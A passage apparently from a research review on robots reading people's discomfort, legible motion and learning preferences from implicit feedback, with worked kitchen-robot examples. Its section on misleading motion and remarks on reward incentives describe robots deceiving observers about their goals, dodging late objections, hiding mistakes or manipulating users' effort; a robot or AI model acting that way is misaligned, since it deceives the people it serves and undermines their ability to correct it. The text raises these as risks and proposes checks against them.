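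*Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect such answers. In the study, 42 people directed a "trainee robot", played by a human actor, as it sorted clothes into baskets. For 26 of them, the actor made deliberate mistakes. Some people apologised or doubted their own instructions. Others showed no immediate reaction and repeated the request more clearly. Reactions also faded as mistakes accumulated, which the researchers suggest may reflect acceptance or resignation. One participant laughed, smiled and leaned towards the actor at the first error, but only smiled and said "ok" at the fourth. People may be more polite to an actor than to a machine, so the study can't supply the missing percentage, but it does make 29% seem far from extreme.

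This makes it risky for the bench robot's system to become less sensitive after such an answer. The adjustment helps if the user's reaction was a false alarm, but if the user was being polite, the system learns to ignore a correct reading. People who find it hardest to complain are the most likely to teach it this. Their reactions may also fade with each error, so the signal weakens while the threshold rises. Confirmed errors don't lower the threshold. It does drift back to its original level, which limits the damage, but a robot that asked often enough could keep it raised all evening. Stiber and colleagues tested people in a single session, so they probably would not have seen this.

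A safer design would treat "it's fine" as an answer about one event. The robot could resume its trip with the pan and still respond just as readily to the woman's next reaction. It should lower its sensitivity only after repeated false alarms, and only if something besides her word confirms that they were false. For example, she might frown just as often when the robot is in another room. For hot or sharp objects, the robot shouldn't lower its sensitivity at all. The wording of the question also matters. "Shall I go round the other side?" is easier to answer honestly than "Is everything all right?", because she can say yes without criticising the robot.

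## Moving so that people can see what the robot intends and react in time

A robot can't respond to people's discomfort until they see what it is about to do and react. If the robot carries the pan straight across the kitchen and turns towards the woman's chair only at the end, she won't lean back until then, however good the detector is. Inattentive people react later still, as the coffee robot's customers did. Designers can give people more time by making the robot's early movement show where it is going. Experiments show that this helps people guess the robot's goal, but there is much less evidence that it makes them correct the robot sooner.

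### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) mathematically defines two properties that are easy to confuse. Motion is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it confidently from the early part of the movement. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. A waiter who walks straight to a table is predictable to the colleague who sent him there, but diners nearby may not know until the last moment which table he is heading for.

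Both definitions rest on a model of the observer. The model assumes that people expect a robot to be efficient, so they judge each possible goal by how sensible the movement so far would be if that were the goal. Let C be the cost of a path, such as its length, and let V_G(Q) be the cost of the cheapest path from a point Q to a goal G. If the robot has moved from its start S to Q, the observer's probability for G is

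P(G | path to Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(path to Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

The numerator reflects the cost of the route so far plus the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from there, and the denominator reflects the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from the start. A goal becomes less probable if the robot's route so far is an inefficient way to reach it. P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved.

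The most predictable path to a known goal is the one with the lowest cost. The legibility score is an average over the whole trip of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal G\*, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G\* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, where f(t) = T − t

and T is the length of the trip in time. The weight f falls steadily to zero, because an observer who works out the goal as the robot arrives has gained nothing.

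### A worked example

Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0) and may put the pan down at the left end of the table, at (−2, 10), or the right end, at (2, 10). It is going to the left end. The woman considers both equally likely at first, and cost is simply distance. Since the two ends are equally far from the start, most of the formula cancels and leaves

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(d_left − d_right)),

where d_left and d_right are the robot's current distances from the two ends.

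Halfway along the straight path, at (−1, 5), the distances are 5.10 and 5.83, so the woman gives the left end a probability of about 68%. If the robot instead swings out through (−3, 5), the distances there are 5.10 and 7.07, and the probability is about 88%. Applying the formulas along both routes gives:

| | Straight path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10.20 | 10.93 |
| Probability of the left end at the (−1, 5) or (−3, 5) point | 68% | 88% |
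| Legibility score | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Distance still to go when the probability reaches 80% | 3.2 | 6.4 |

The exaggerated route is about 7% longer but gives twice as much warning time. At one unit per second, a woman who reacts once she is 80% sure would have 6.4 seconds before the pan arrives instead of 3.2. The pasta-box detector took about 3.25 seconds to report an error, so on the straight path it would report one just as the pan reached the table.

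These percentages depend on how sharply the observer distinguishes efficient from inefficient movement. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) represent this in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* by dividing the cost by a number λ, which is larger for people who are texting, talking or carrying something. With λ = 2, the woman's 68% and 88% fall to 59% and 73%. With a very large λ, she would be guessing whichever path the robot took.

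### How much exaggeration helps

In the mathematical model, a robot choosing between two goals can keep raising its legibility score by swinging ever wider, but real observers eventually get confused. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the cost of the path, C ≤ β, and tested how large the cap should be. They showed people a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and asked them to stop it as soon as they felt sure which goal it was heading for. Each person saw one of seven paths, from fully predictable to very exaggerated, and 297 people gave usable answers.

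Scores for fast, correct guesses rose with β up to 40 and then stopped rising. (β is in units of half the integral of squared speed, not length.) In a follow-up with 90 people, Dragan and Srinivasa showed only the first half of the path. People who saw the β = 320 path were less confident than those who saw the β = 40 path, and they believed more strongly that the robot was heading for neither goal. The formula can't represent that belief because it divides all the probability among the goals on its list.

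Predictable motion is still preferable when people know the goal. If the robot takes the pan to the same place every evening, the woman gains nothing from a wide swing and may wonder what has gone wrong. In the reaching experiment by Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues, people gave an erratic robot arm more room, which also suggests that unexpected movement has drawbacks.

### Do people correct a legible robot sooner?

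In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether clearer motion improves people's corrections. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. They could push the arm towards the correct hole whenever they chose. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but its paths were fixed in advance and everyone received the maximum payment.

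Without intervention, the competent robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts and the incompetent one in 25%. Half of the planned failures ended at a hole of the wrong colour, and the rest missed the holes. Each robot moved predictably, legibly, or illegibly (starting towards holes it was not going to use), which gave six conditions with ten people in each.

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot and overlook its failures, and to interfere needlessly with the incompetent one. They report the opposite:

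| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Their explanation is that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

The first row of that table is doubtful because it conflicts with another figure in the paper. Everyone who supervised the incompetent robot saw 48 attempts that would fail and 16 that would succeed. If they let 11.3% of the failures pass, or about five each, failures would make up about a quarter of the attempts they left alone, but the paper reports 4.1%. Even if a few careless people were responsible for all the missed failures, the average share would be at least about 8.5%.

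The numbers fit well if the paper switched the labels of these two measures. In that case, people missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent robot's, the pattern Wang and colleagues expected. The figures for needless corrections may have a similar problem, but the published totals aren't enough to tell. Until someone checks the raw data, we can't safely conclude that people withhold needed corrections from an incompetent robot.

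The timing results don't depend on those labels. With legible motion, people first corrected the competent robot after 13.6 seconds on average and the incompetent one after 14.8. With predictable motion, the times were 13.5 and 14.3 seconds. When people stepped in, the competent robot had about 15% of its path left and the incompetent robot only about 4%. The statistical tests treat some 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent, so the p-values are too small, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the pattern suggests that someone used to a clumsy robot may not object until the pan has almost arrived. The pattern also makes silence hard to interpret, which matters for systems that treat it as approval.

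Wang and colleagues found no evidence that people corrected a legible robot earlier than a predictable one, and the averages above are slightly later for legible motion. The type of motion also didn't reliably affect how well people judged whether a correction was necessary. People who pushed harder or for longer generally placed the shape a little more precisely, but this link was weaker when an incompetent robot moved legibly than when it moved predictably.

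With ten people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Legible motion also had little chance to help in this task. The arm moved slowly, most people waited until near the end, and an early curve could not have revealed that the arm would narrowly miss the right hole. The robot with the pan is a better case for legible motion, because the woman wants to know early which of two well-separated places it is going to. Even so, people who can infer a robot's goal sooner won't necessarily object sooner.

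### Showing people what they need to know

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor already knows that it is heading for the other end. The straight path is both the most predictable and the most legible in showing the robot's destination. But the pedestrian doesn't know whether to step left or right, so Goyal and colleagues apply the legibility formula to the side on which the robot will pass.

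In the first of two studies, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway to put stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way. People walked more smoothly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination, particularly if it updated the side as they moved. They also rated it as more competent and less demanding. In the second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this. People may benefit from clearer motion without noticing it, so questionnaires alone may miss the benefit.

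A robot that helps someone with a task has another thing to reveal, which is its guess about what they want. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied robot arms that people steer with a joystick while software infers which object they are reaching for and helps. If a cup stands next to the tissues, the most efficient help looks the same whichever object the software has inferred. Liu and colleagues score each possible movement a by how much better it fits the inferred goal θ\* than the most similar alternative:

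L(a) = log π(a | θ\*) − log max π(a | θ), with the maximum over the other goals.

Here π(a | θ) is the probability that a person aiming for θ would make that movement. The robot chooses a movement that scores well on both L and progress towards the goal. It recalculates this at every moment, so it can adapt when the person changes direction. The original method instead plans a whole path in advance.

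Twenty people tried legible assistance in a simulation with two objects close together. The researchers paused each trial halfway through and asked whether the robot had understood what the person wanted. With ordinary assistance, people answered yes in 38% of trials and correctly named the goal the robot had inferred in 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With moderately legible assistance, both figures rose to 96%. In a second experiment, 15 people used a real robot arm, and legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27%, but trips took 12% longer.

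This is the kind of information people need to correct a robot early, but the experiments didn't test how well they correct it. Liu and colleagues say that they did not directly evaluate cases in which the robot is confident and wrong. Their system could make such cases difficult for the user. As the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the goal, the weight on the user's joystick falls from 0.6 to as little as 0.2. At that point, if the user pushes directly away from the object at full speed, the combined command is

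0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6,

so the arm continues towards the wrong object at 60% of full speed until the user's resistance lowers the robot's confidence.

Letting go of the joystick is worse, because the system then gives the robot full control. It would respond the same way whether the user let go out of trust or in alarm. A face or grip sensor might help tell the two apart, but a designer could avoid much of the danger by making the arm slow down when the user resists.

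### Newer ways to generate legible motion

Recent methods use diffusion models, which start with random noise and refine it step by step into a path. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) trained one on varied curved paths, each labelled with a legibility score. An engineer can then request any score from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (most predictable) to 1 (most legible). A second model turns the path into arm movements.

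Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) automate the choice in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*. Their software draws an ellipse around the robot's route and checks whether another possible goal lies inside it. If so, the robot exaggerates its path. Otherwise, it takes an efficient one. In a simulated reaching task, the efficiency score (scaled to the training examples) was 0.43 when the goals were easy to confuse and 0.80 when they weren't. The method also ran on a real arm, but took about five seconds to generate a path, which is acceptable before a trip but too slow for replanning when someone flinches.

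Both teams measured legibility with formulas and did not test their methods on people. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) give reason to distrust such measurements in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*. They filmed eight handmade paths of an arm reaching for one of three objects and showed portions of them to 640 people, who guessed the target. They compared the guesses with the scores from ten published formulas. Most correlations were only around 0.5 in size, and scores from the formulas that rewarded short paths were negatively correlated with people's accuracy.

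In a second test with 102 people and a simulated arm, people's viewing angle affected how well they guessed. Most of the formulas ignore viewing angle, so they give a path the same score for everyone in the room. The woman in the chair sees the pan's sideways swing clearly if she faces the robot, but might barely notice the swing if it comes directly towards her. These formulas are useful for generating candidate paths, but tests with people are needed to confirm that the paths are readable.

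### Many possible goals

Most experiments on legible motion involve two or three well-spaced goals, but a kitchen can have more goals, closer together. Suppose the robot could also put the pan down in the middle of the table, at (0, 10). At the same two points as before, the woman's probability for the left end falls from 68% to 43% on the straight path and from 88% to 65% on the exaggerated one. If the robot is going to the middle, she gives that goal a probability of only about 38% when the robot is halfway there, and swinging to either side would lower it further. Dragan and Srinivasa also found that the most legible path to a goal between two others is the straight one.

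Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, asked 40 people to watch a real robot arm reach for one of five objects in a row or one of 20 objects crowded together. The arm stopped partway, and people ranked their guesses about which object it was reaching for. The researchers compared an established method for planning the arm's motion with their own, which treats the target as attracting the arm and every other object as repelling it. The methods did equally well with five objects. With 20, people's guesses were further from the target for both methods, but the new method did better.

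The results with five objects would not have shown which method was better for a crowded table. Participants also disagreed about what would help. Many disliked sharp turns, and some wanted the arm to move straight to the object. When there are too many goals to distinguish by movement, the robot needs another way to signal where it is going.

### Body motion compared with words and lights

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several signals on the four-legged robot Spot. In an online survey, 210 people each watched ten short videos of the robot turning, passing someone, starting to move or meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. The robot gave no signal, moved its body expressively, or used lights, speech or a text display. Participants chose what they thought it would do next from six options.

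| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body motion | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

Without a signal, people did no better than random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time. Body motion tripled their accuracy but did not make them more confident or trusting. Their average confidence was slightly lower than with no signal (4.2 compared with 4.7 out of 7).

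The comparison gave words an advantage. Speech and text such as "TURNING LEFT" practically gave viewers the answer, the display was enlarged in the videos, and there was no street noise or glare. Cohen and colleagues had also not optimised the body movements, such as leaning and bowing, for legibility. Even so, a household robot that can speak should probably announce "I'm taking the pan to the left end of the table" and also move legibly. The woman can understand the announcement without looking at the robot, while its movement gives her continuous evidence of what it is actually doing and doesn't depend on her hearing or language.

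### Exaggeration that alarms people

The same movement that reveals a robot's goal can also make people uncomfortable. Suppose the woman's chair is at (−4, 6) in the worked example. The straight path passes 2.7 units from her, but the exaggerated path passes only 1.2 units away. She learns sooner where the pan is going because the robot briefly brings it towards her. If she leans back, she may be objecting to that swing rather than to the destination. In a simulated scene with an obstacle, Dragan and Srinivasa likewise found that the legible path went much closer to the obstacle than people would expect.

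Some participants in Liu and colleagues' simulation had a milder form of this complaint, finding the strongest legibility setting too assertive. On average, participants rated that setting as more intuitive than the medium one but rated collaboration no higher. Wang and colleagues, however, cite earlier research in which legible motion improved perceived safety and comfort. Designers should still include distance from people in the path planner's cost function, so that the robot doesn't frighten someone in order to make its intent clearer. In the example, the robot could swing less, slow down, or say where it is going.

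### Motion designed to mislead

A planner can also use the observer model to deceive, by raising the probability of a false goal instead of the true one. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics to deception. In the example, a robot could reach the left end of the table by way of (3, 5). At that point, the woman would give the left end a probability of only 12%, and she would consider the right end more likely until the pan was 2.8 units from its real destination. The route is about 26% longer than the straight one, but the detour may be worthwhile for a robot if a late objection is easier to ignore than an early one.

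Wallkotter and colleagues designed one robot path to confuse viewers, and most viewers initially guessed the wrong object as the robot's goal. Another of their paths also misled people at first, though it wasn't designed to. A robot can therefore mislead people about its goal by accident, and one that learns from complaints could come to prefer misleading paths because fewer people object in time.

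People can enjoy misleading motion when they are safe and soon get what they came for. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) copied the street vendors who offer a cone and snatch it away several times before handing it over. Their robot arm held a toy cone on a long rod and used five tricks to dodge the person's hand. Each of the 90 people whose data they analysed also received a cone without tricks. People enjoyed the teasing version more and thought the robot more competent, but they trusted it less and felt less safe. The loss of trust matters more in a kitchen, where a person who has learned to doubt a robot's movements can no longer use them to decide when to object.

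Robots can also use movement to influence how much work people do. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), a person and a robot jointly kept a pendulum upright, but the robot also earned a reward for getting the person to do more of the balancing. It planned its actions assuming that the person would learn from them. This could be useful in physiotherapy, where the patient has agreed to be made to work, but someone who believes the robot is only trying to help has not agreed to that.

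Manufacturers could check for misleading paths before a robot moves. For example, software could reject a route if the true goal's probability is much lower on that route than on the straight path, unless an obstacle makes the detour necessary. The woman's kitchen robot would then reject the route through (3, 5), where the probability is 12%, compared with 68% on the straight path. Because the formulas match people's guesses only moderately well, manufacturers should also show people a sample of the accepted routes, viewed from where they would be sitting, and ask them where the robot is going.

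## Learning what people want from how they react

When the woman leans back from the pan, the robot can stop without identifying why she did it. To choose a better route in future, it must estimate what she disliked and whether she will dislike it again. It has only a second or two to decide whether to stop, but it can observe her over many dinners before choosing a new route.

### Updating a belief about what someone wants

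A designer first assumes how likely each reaction would be under each possible preference. When the robot observes a reaction, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(preference | reaction) ∝ P(reaction | preference) · P(preference).

Suppose that 30% of people dislike it when a robot passes close to them. They step back from 60% of close passes, and everyone else steps back from 10%, perhaps to make room. If a robot passed 1,000 different people, the counts would be:

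| | Steps back | Does not step back |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes close passes | 180 | 120 |
| Does not mind them | 70 | 630 |

Of the 250 people who step back, 180 dislike close passes, so a step back raises the robot's estimate of the chance that a person dislikes them from 30% to 72%. Of the 750 who don't step back, 120 dislike close passes, so not stepping back lowers the estimate from 30% to 16%.

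These figures apply only if the robot always detects correctly whether someone stepped back. If its detector catches 80% of steps back and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, detecting a step back raises the belief to only 57%, and detecting none lowers it to 20%.

### How much silence tells the robot

Now suppose the designer wrongly assumes that people who mind close passes step back 95% of the time. The robot would expect only 15 of the 300 people who mind to stay put, so when someone doesn't react, its estimate of the chance that she minds falls to about 2%. The same lack of reaction now leads the robot to conclude that she doesn't mind, because it overestimates how readily she would show discomfort.

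The mistake also makes the robot slow to revise its estimate. If the woman stays put one evening and steps back the next, a robot with the right assumptions ends up at 53%, while the overconfident one reaches only 18%.

Repeated silence is even easier to misread, and correct figures don't prevent the mistake. If each evening were independent evidence, three evenings without a reaction would lower the belief from 30% to under 4%. But the 60% may mean that 60% of the people who mind always step back and the rest never do. If the 10% is also a share of people, silent evenings after the first add no evidence, and the belief should stay at 16%.

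Some people barely react to a robot's mistakes. In Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task*, 11 people taught a small humanoid robot to dance the Hokey Pokey, and the robot made deliberate mistakes. Three of them hardly reacted, even to mistakes they reported when the robot asked whether it had danced correctly. The most expressive person reacted more than twice as often as the average participant.

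Reactions also tend to fade. Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, analysed the faces of 72 people who each played six games of Space Invaders with a robot. In the last four games, the robot's spaceship crossed to the player's side to help. Players' faces moved more during these visits in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth. The timing of the robot's help also changed after the fourth game, which may explain part of the drop. But players also reacted less to the last visit of the fourth game than to the first visit of the third, and the robot used the same strategy in both games. In a second dataset, 40 people became slightly less expressive over the course of a photo session with a robot, although the trend was weak.

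Suppose that over a few weeks, the chance that a person steps back when she minds what the robot is doing falls from 60% to 30%. An evening when she doesn't step back should then lower the robot's estimate of the probability that she minds from 30% to only 25%. If the robot kept using the 60% figure, it would become more and more confident that she approved while her reactions were becoming less informative.

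### Learning what faces mean from data

A designer can use recordings to estimate how reactions relate to preferences instead of guessing. EMPATHIC, the 2020 framework by Cui and colleagues, does this in two stages. In the first, people watch a machine perform a task with known rewards, and a neural network learns to predict those rewards from their faces. In the second, people watch a machine that has not been given the reward function, and the machine uses the network's predictions to infer what they want.

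For the first stage, 17 people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned them $6 for each passenger and cost them $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The money gave them a reason to care. The researchers never asked them to teach the taxi or be expressive. They had the taxi sometimes head for passengers and sometimes for roadblocks or parked cars.

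Six of the researchers first tried the network's task themselves. They watched each person's face next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and then ranked the three kinds of object by value. On average, they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best researcher got about 78%. So the faces contained some information about the objects' values, but even attentive people found it hard to read.

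The network received facial action units and head movements but no information about the game, so that it could later be used for other tasks. It ranked the objects better than chance on episodes kept out of training, although these came from the same 17 people as the training data. Reactions to the two kinds of collision looked much alike, so a robot may learn from a face that someone disliked an event but not how much.

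In the second stage, ten new people each watched a taxi that started with no information about which objects were valuable. After each event, it used the viewer's reaction to update the probabilities of the six possible rankings of the objects, then drove as if the most probable one were true. It did better than a randomly driven taxi in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the rankings that lead to the best driving ended up the most probable. If those are the two rankings that put passengers first, guessing would have succeeded in about three sessions. The test was preliminary, but it is important because the learning worked live and with new people.

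Cui and colleagues also tested the network on a different task. Fourteen of the original participants watched a real robot arm sort cans and other objects, with money again at stake. The researchers averaged the network's scores over each movement and everyone who saw it, then ranked eight movements from worst to best. The ranking agreed fairly well with the movements' true values (Kendall's τ = 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

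That is encouraging evidence that facial reactions mean similar things in different tasks. But the network had already trained on these people's faces, and pooling reactions from up to 14 viewers removes much of the noise. A household robot might have only one viewer, who is busy reading or cooking and has no bet on what the robot does.

### Brain responses as rewards

Other researchers use signals that people don't show on their faces at all. When someone notices an error, their brain produces a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can pick up. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turned this response into a reward for a robot that learns by trial and error. If a decoder estimates the probability of an error response as p, then

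reward = 1 − p.

The robot had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting the objects around it. It also received rewards for completing this task and penalties for collisions. Late in training, the robot succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain-based reward, 0% with only the task rewards and penalties, and 54% when engineers added a detailed reward for following a good path. Kim and colleagues call the brain-based result comparable to the engineered one. That seems generous, though success varied so much between runs that the true gap is uncertain.

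The robot arm existed only in a physics simulator, and nobody watched it move. The brain signals were recorded in an earlier study from 12 people watching a different, real robot. To replay the recordings, the simulation presumably needed a rule for deciding which of the arm's movements a person would have seen as errors. If so, the arm learned from that rule's output, with noise added by a decoder that was right about 70–90% of the time for most people. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn from rewards that noisy, but it didn't test whether a person's brain would respond usefully to a pan that passes a little too close.

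The weight given to the brain signal also affects learning. In a master's thesis on the same system, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.7 and got faster learning and the highest overall scores. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports faster learning, for a seven-joint arm that had to reach past obstacles, but the brain signal only sometimes improved the success rate. A heavy weight makes sense only if the decoder is reliable, and it also gives the robot a stronger incentive to hide its mistakes.

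### Which action caused the reaction?

A robot does several things in the few seconds before a person frowns, so it has to work out which of them the frown is about. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. TAMER, a framework for training machines through human feedback, handles it by dividing the blame. As *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, TAMER uses a probability distribution f for how long people take to respond. If an action began s seconds before the reaction and ended e seconds before it, then

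credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = e to x = s.

Suppose the woman's reactions take between 0.5 and 3.5 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. The robot turns towards her chair, speeds up, and starts to lower the pan, and then she frowns:

| Action | Time before the frown | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Turning towards her | 4 to 2.5 seconds | 33% |
| Speeding up | 2.5 to 1 seconds | 50% |
| Lowering the pan | The last second | 17% |

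If the robot attributed her frown to what it was doing at that moment, it would pick the least likely of the three actions. In the experiments of *DQN-TAMER* (2018), human feedback could make learning worse if the machine treated it as immediate. Allowing for a delay helped even when the assumed distribution of delays was wrong, which is useful because nobody knows the right one. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) calls the best choice of distribution unclear and largely unexplored, and notes that researchers often use a flat one, as in the example above. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) divides spoken feedback among recent actions using a gamma distribution rather than a flat one.

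Involuntary reactions are harder than button presses to match to the actions that caused them, because people also react to what they expect. Cui and colleagues found that reactions to the taxi tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. The woman may frown at a turn that the robot hasn't made yet, and a distribution that covers only past actions will link her frown to the wrong one. Hayes and colleagues could not reliably tell when people noticed a dancing robot's mistake, so they counted everything a person did while the robot danced with the limb involved as a response to the mistake. Distracted people, such as the hallway coffee robot's slowest customers, are harder still to interpret because they react late, and a kitchen robot may have crossed the room by then.

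More data won't help if the robot always does the same things in the same order. If it speeds up every time it turns towards her, it can't tell from her frowns whether she dislikes the speed or the turn. The robot could vary one thing at a time, for example by turning at an even speed on some evenings, as long as every variation is safe.

### Pushing the robot by hand

Moving a robot's arm by hand to correct it gives the robot much clearer information than frowning does. The push shows which part of the movement was wrong and where the arm should have been. But the person has to notice the problem, reach the arm and move it, which is dangerous when the arm is holding hot oil. Cui and colleagues expected facial reactions to be less informative than deliberate teaching over the same amount of time, but reacting takes no effort.

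Most methods learn from the path along which the person moves the arm and ignore when they stepped in. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used the timing as well. Their data came from the task in which people supervised an arm putting coloured shapes into holes, and included 3,585 corrections from 120 people. For each possible goal g, a neural network predicted when people would step in, given the path the robot had planned. Bayes' rule then gives

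P(g | timing, path) ∝ P(timing | g, path).

People are unlikely to push the arm early if it is heading straight for the right hole, so an early push is evidence that they want a different one. Wang and colleagues combined the timing of the push with where people grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it. For corrections made in the first 90% of the robot's path, this combination located the goal better than timing alone or position and direction alone. When they included later corrections, adding timing to position and direction made the estimate worse, since people were often already holding the arm close to the hole. Timing also didn't improve the estimate once it included where the person let go.

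*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026), a follow-up with Fitzgerald, turns each correction into a set of comparisons. One kind assumes that the person prefers the corrected movement to what the robot was about to do. Another assumes that, in the person's eyes, the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until they stepped in. A neural network then learns to give higher scores to the preferred moments of behaviour.

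On 876 corrections, comparisons with the corrected movement were best for inferring the goal, while comparisons from before the intervention were best for predicting when someone was about to step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. Using both kinds worked well for both purposes, including with people who were not in the training data. For a kitchen robot, predicting interventions may be more valuable than inferring the goal, because the robot could slow down before the woman has to object. But Wang tested the method only on recordings, and no robot has yet used it to change its behaviour.

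This method learns only from trials in which someone intervened. Wang cites earlier work that also learns from decisions not to intervene, which has the same weakness as the 95% assumption about stepping back. People sometimes withhold a correction or wait until the movement is almost over, so a robot shouldn't treat a lack of intervention as approval.

Even a firm push can be ambiguous. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. A learner may pick the wrong change as the reason for the push. They cite earlier work that reduced such mistakes by updating only the feature that changed most.

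Their own solution is to replay the same robot movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the laptop must be the problem. They tested this with a cup next to the laptop. One of their models learned from examples of moving the laptop that only the laptop mattered, but none learned this from examples of moving the robot. The researchers produced all the examples themselves, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would find this natural. Rearranging the scene is also more work than pushing the robot, since people have to edit a virtual scene in extended reality.

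A more serious problem arises when the true reason for a reaction isn't among those the robot can consider. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) simulated 500 people teaching a robot a task with three relevant features. When an established learning method included only two of the features, it performed worse as people gave it more feedback, because it attributed their answers to those two. If the woman leans back because the oil is spitting, and the robot can consider only distance and speed, it will draw a false conclusion each time she leans. It may learn to keep far away from her while still carrying spitting oil.

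### Combining reactions with explicit feedback

Deliberate feedback can resolve some of this ambiguity, and reactions can supply information between one deliberate answer and the next. Candon tested whether reactions add anything to what people say when asked. In an online study, 194 people each played two games of Space Invaders with an artificial teammate that came to help either early or late in the game. Afterwards, they said which behaviour they preferred, if either. Four standard types of classifier tried to predict the answer from a survey about each game, with and without measurements of the player's face, gaze and head. Their best macro F1 scores were:

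| Classifier | Survey only | Survey and reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Guessing in proportion to how common each answer was would score about 0.33. Reactions improved three of the four classifiers a little, and adding information about what happened in the game raised the best score to 0.60. Part of the improvement may be luck, because Candon chose each score as the best from several ways of preparing the data, and there were many more ways to prepare the reactions than the survey answers. The survey was hard to improve on because it asked people how much they had liked the teammate's behaviour.

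Candon's later method, PIE, combines button presses with a different implicit signal, the person's own work. A robot passes ingredients to someone who is making a pizza. If the person puts the cheese on before the sauce, the robot infers that they prefer that order and passes the ingredients accordingly. PIE assumes that people choose an action a with probability

P(a) ∝ exp(β · R(a)),

where R(a) is how good the action is by the person's own standards and β is how consistently they choose good actions.

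In simulation, the average error in the robot's estimate of people's preferences was 0.25 with buttons alone, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.15 with both. With 21 real people, the errors were 1.01, 0.91 and 0.85, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). By a more practical measure, the robot would have acted against the person's preferences 47% of the time with buttons alone, 33% with actions alone and 36% with both, so the buttons did not clearly improve on watching what people did.

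In the simulations, the robot also learned less accurately when it misjudged β by assuming that simulated people chose more consistently than they did. Expecting everyone who feels uncomfortable to step back is a similar mistake.

After the woman in the kitchen steps back, the robot could resolve much of its remaining doubt by asking whether it should keep further away. If people answer accurately 90% of the time, a "yes" would raise its belief that she dislikes close passes from 72% to 96%, and a "no" would lower it to 22%.

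Her answer could also help the robot interpret her silence. Suppose she says she dislikes close passes, but the robot recorded her stepping back from only two of the last ten. It should assume that she shows discomfort about 20% of the time she feels it, instead of 60%. If it later tries something new that 30% of people dislike, and she doesn't react, its estimate of the chance that she dislikes it should fall only from 30% to about 28%. Because reactions fade and ten passes is a small sample, the robot should occasionally recheck the 20% figure by asking her.

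## Reading dissatisfaction and unease in conversation

A chat assistant can't see whether a user who types "ok, I guess" is frowning, so it has only the words and their timing to go on. These show more than one might expect, because many people complain in passing when an answer disappoints them. But neither complaints nor thanks establish whether the answer was right.

### What people type instead of frowning

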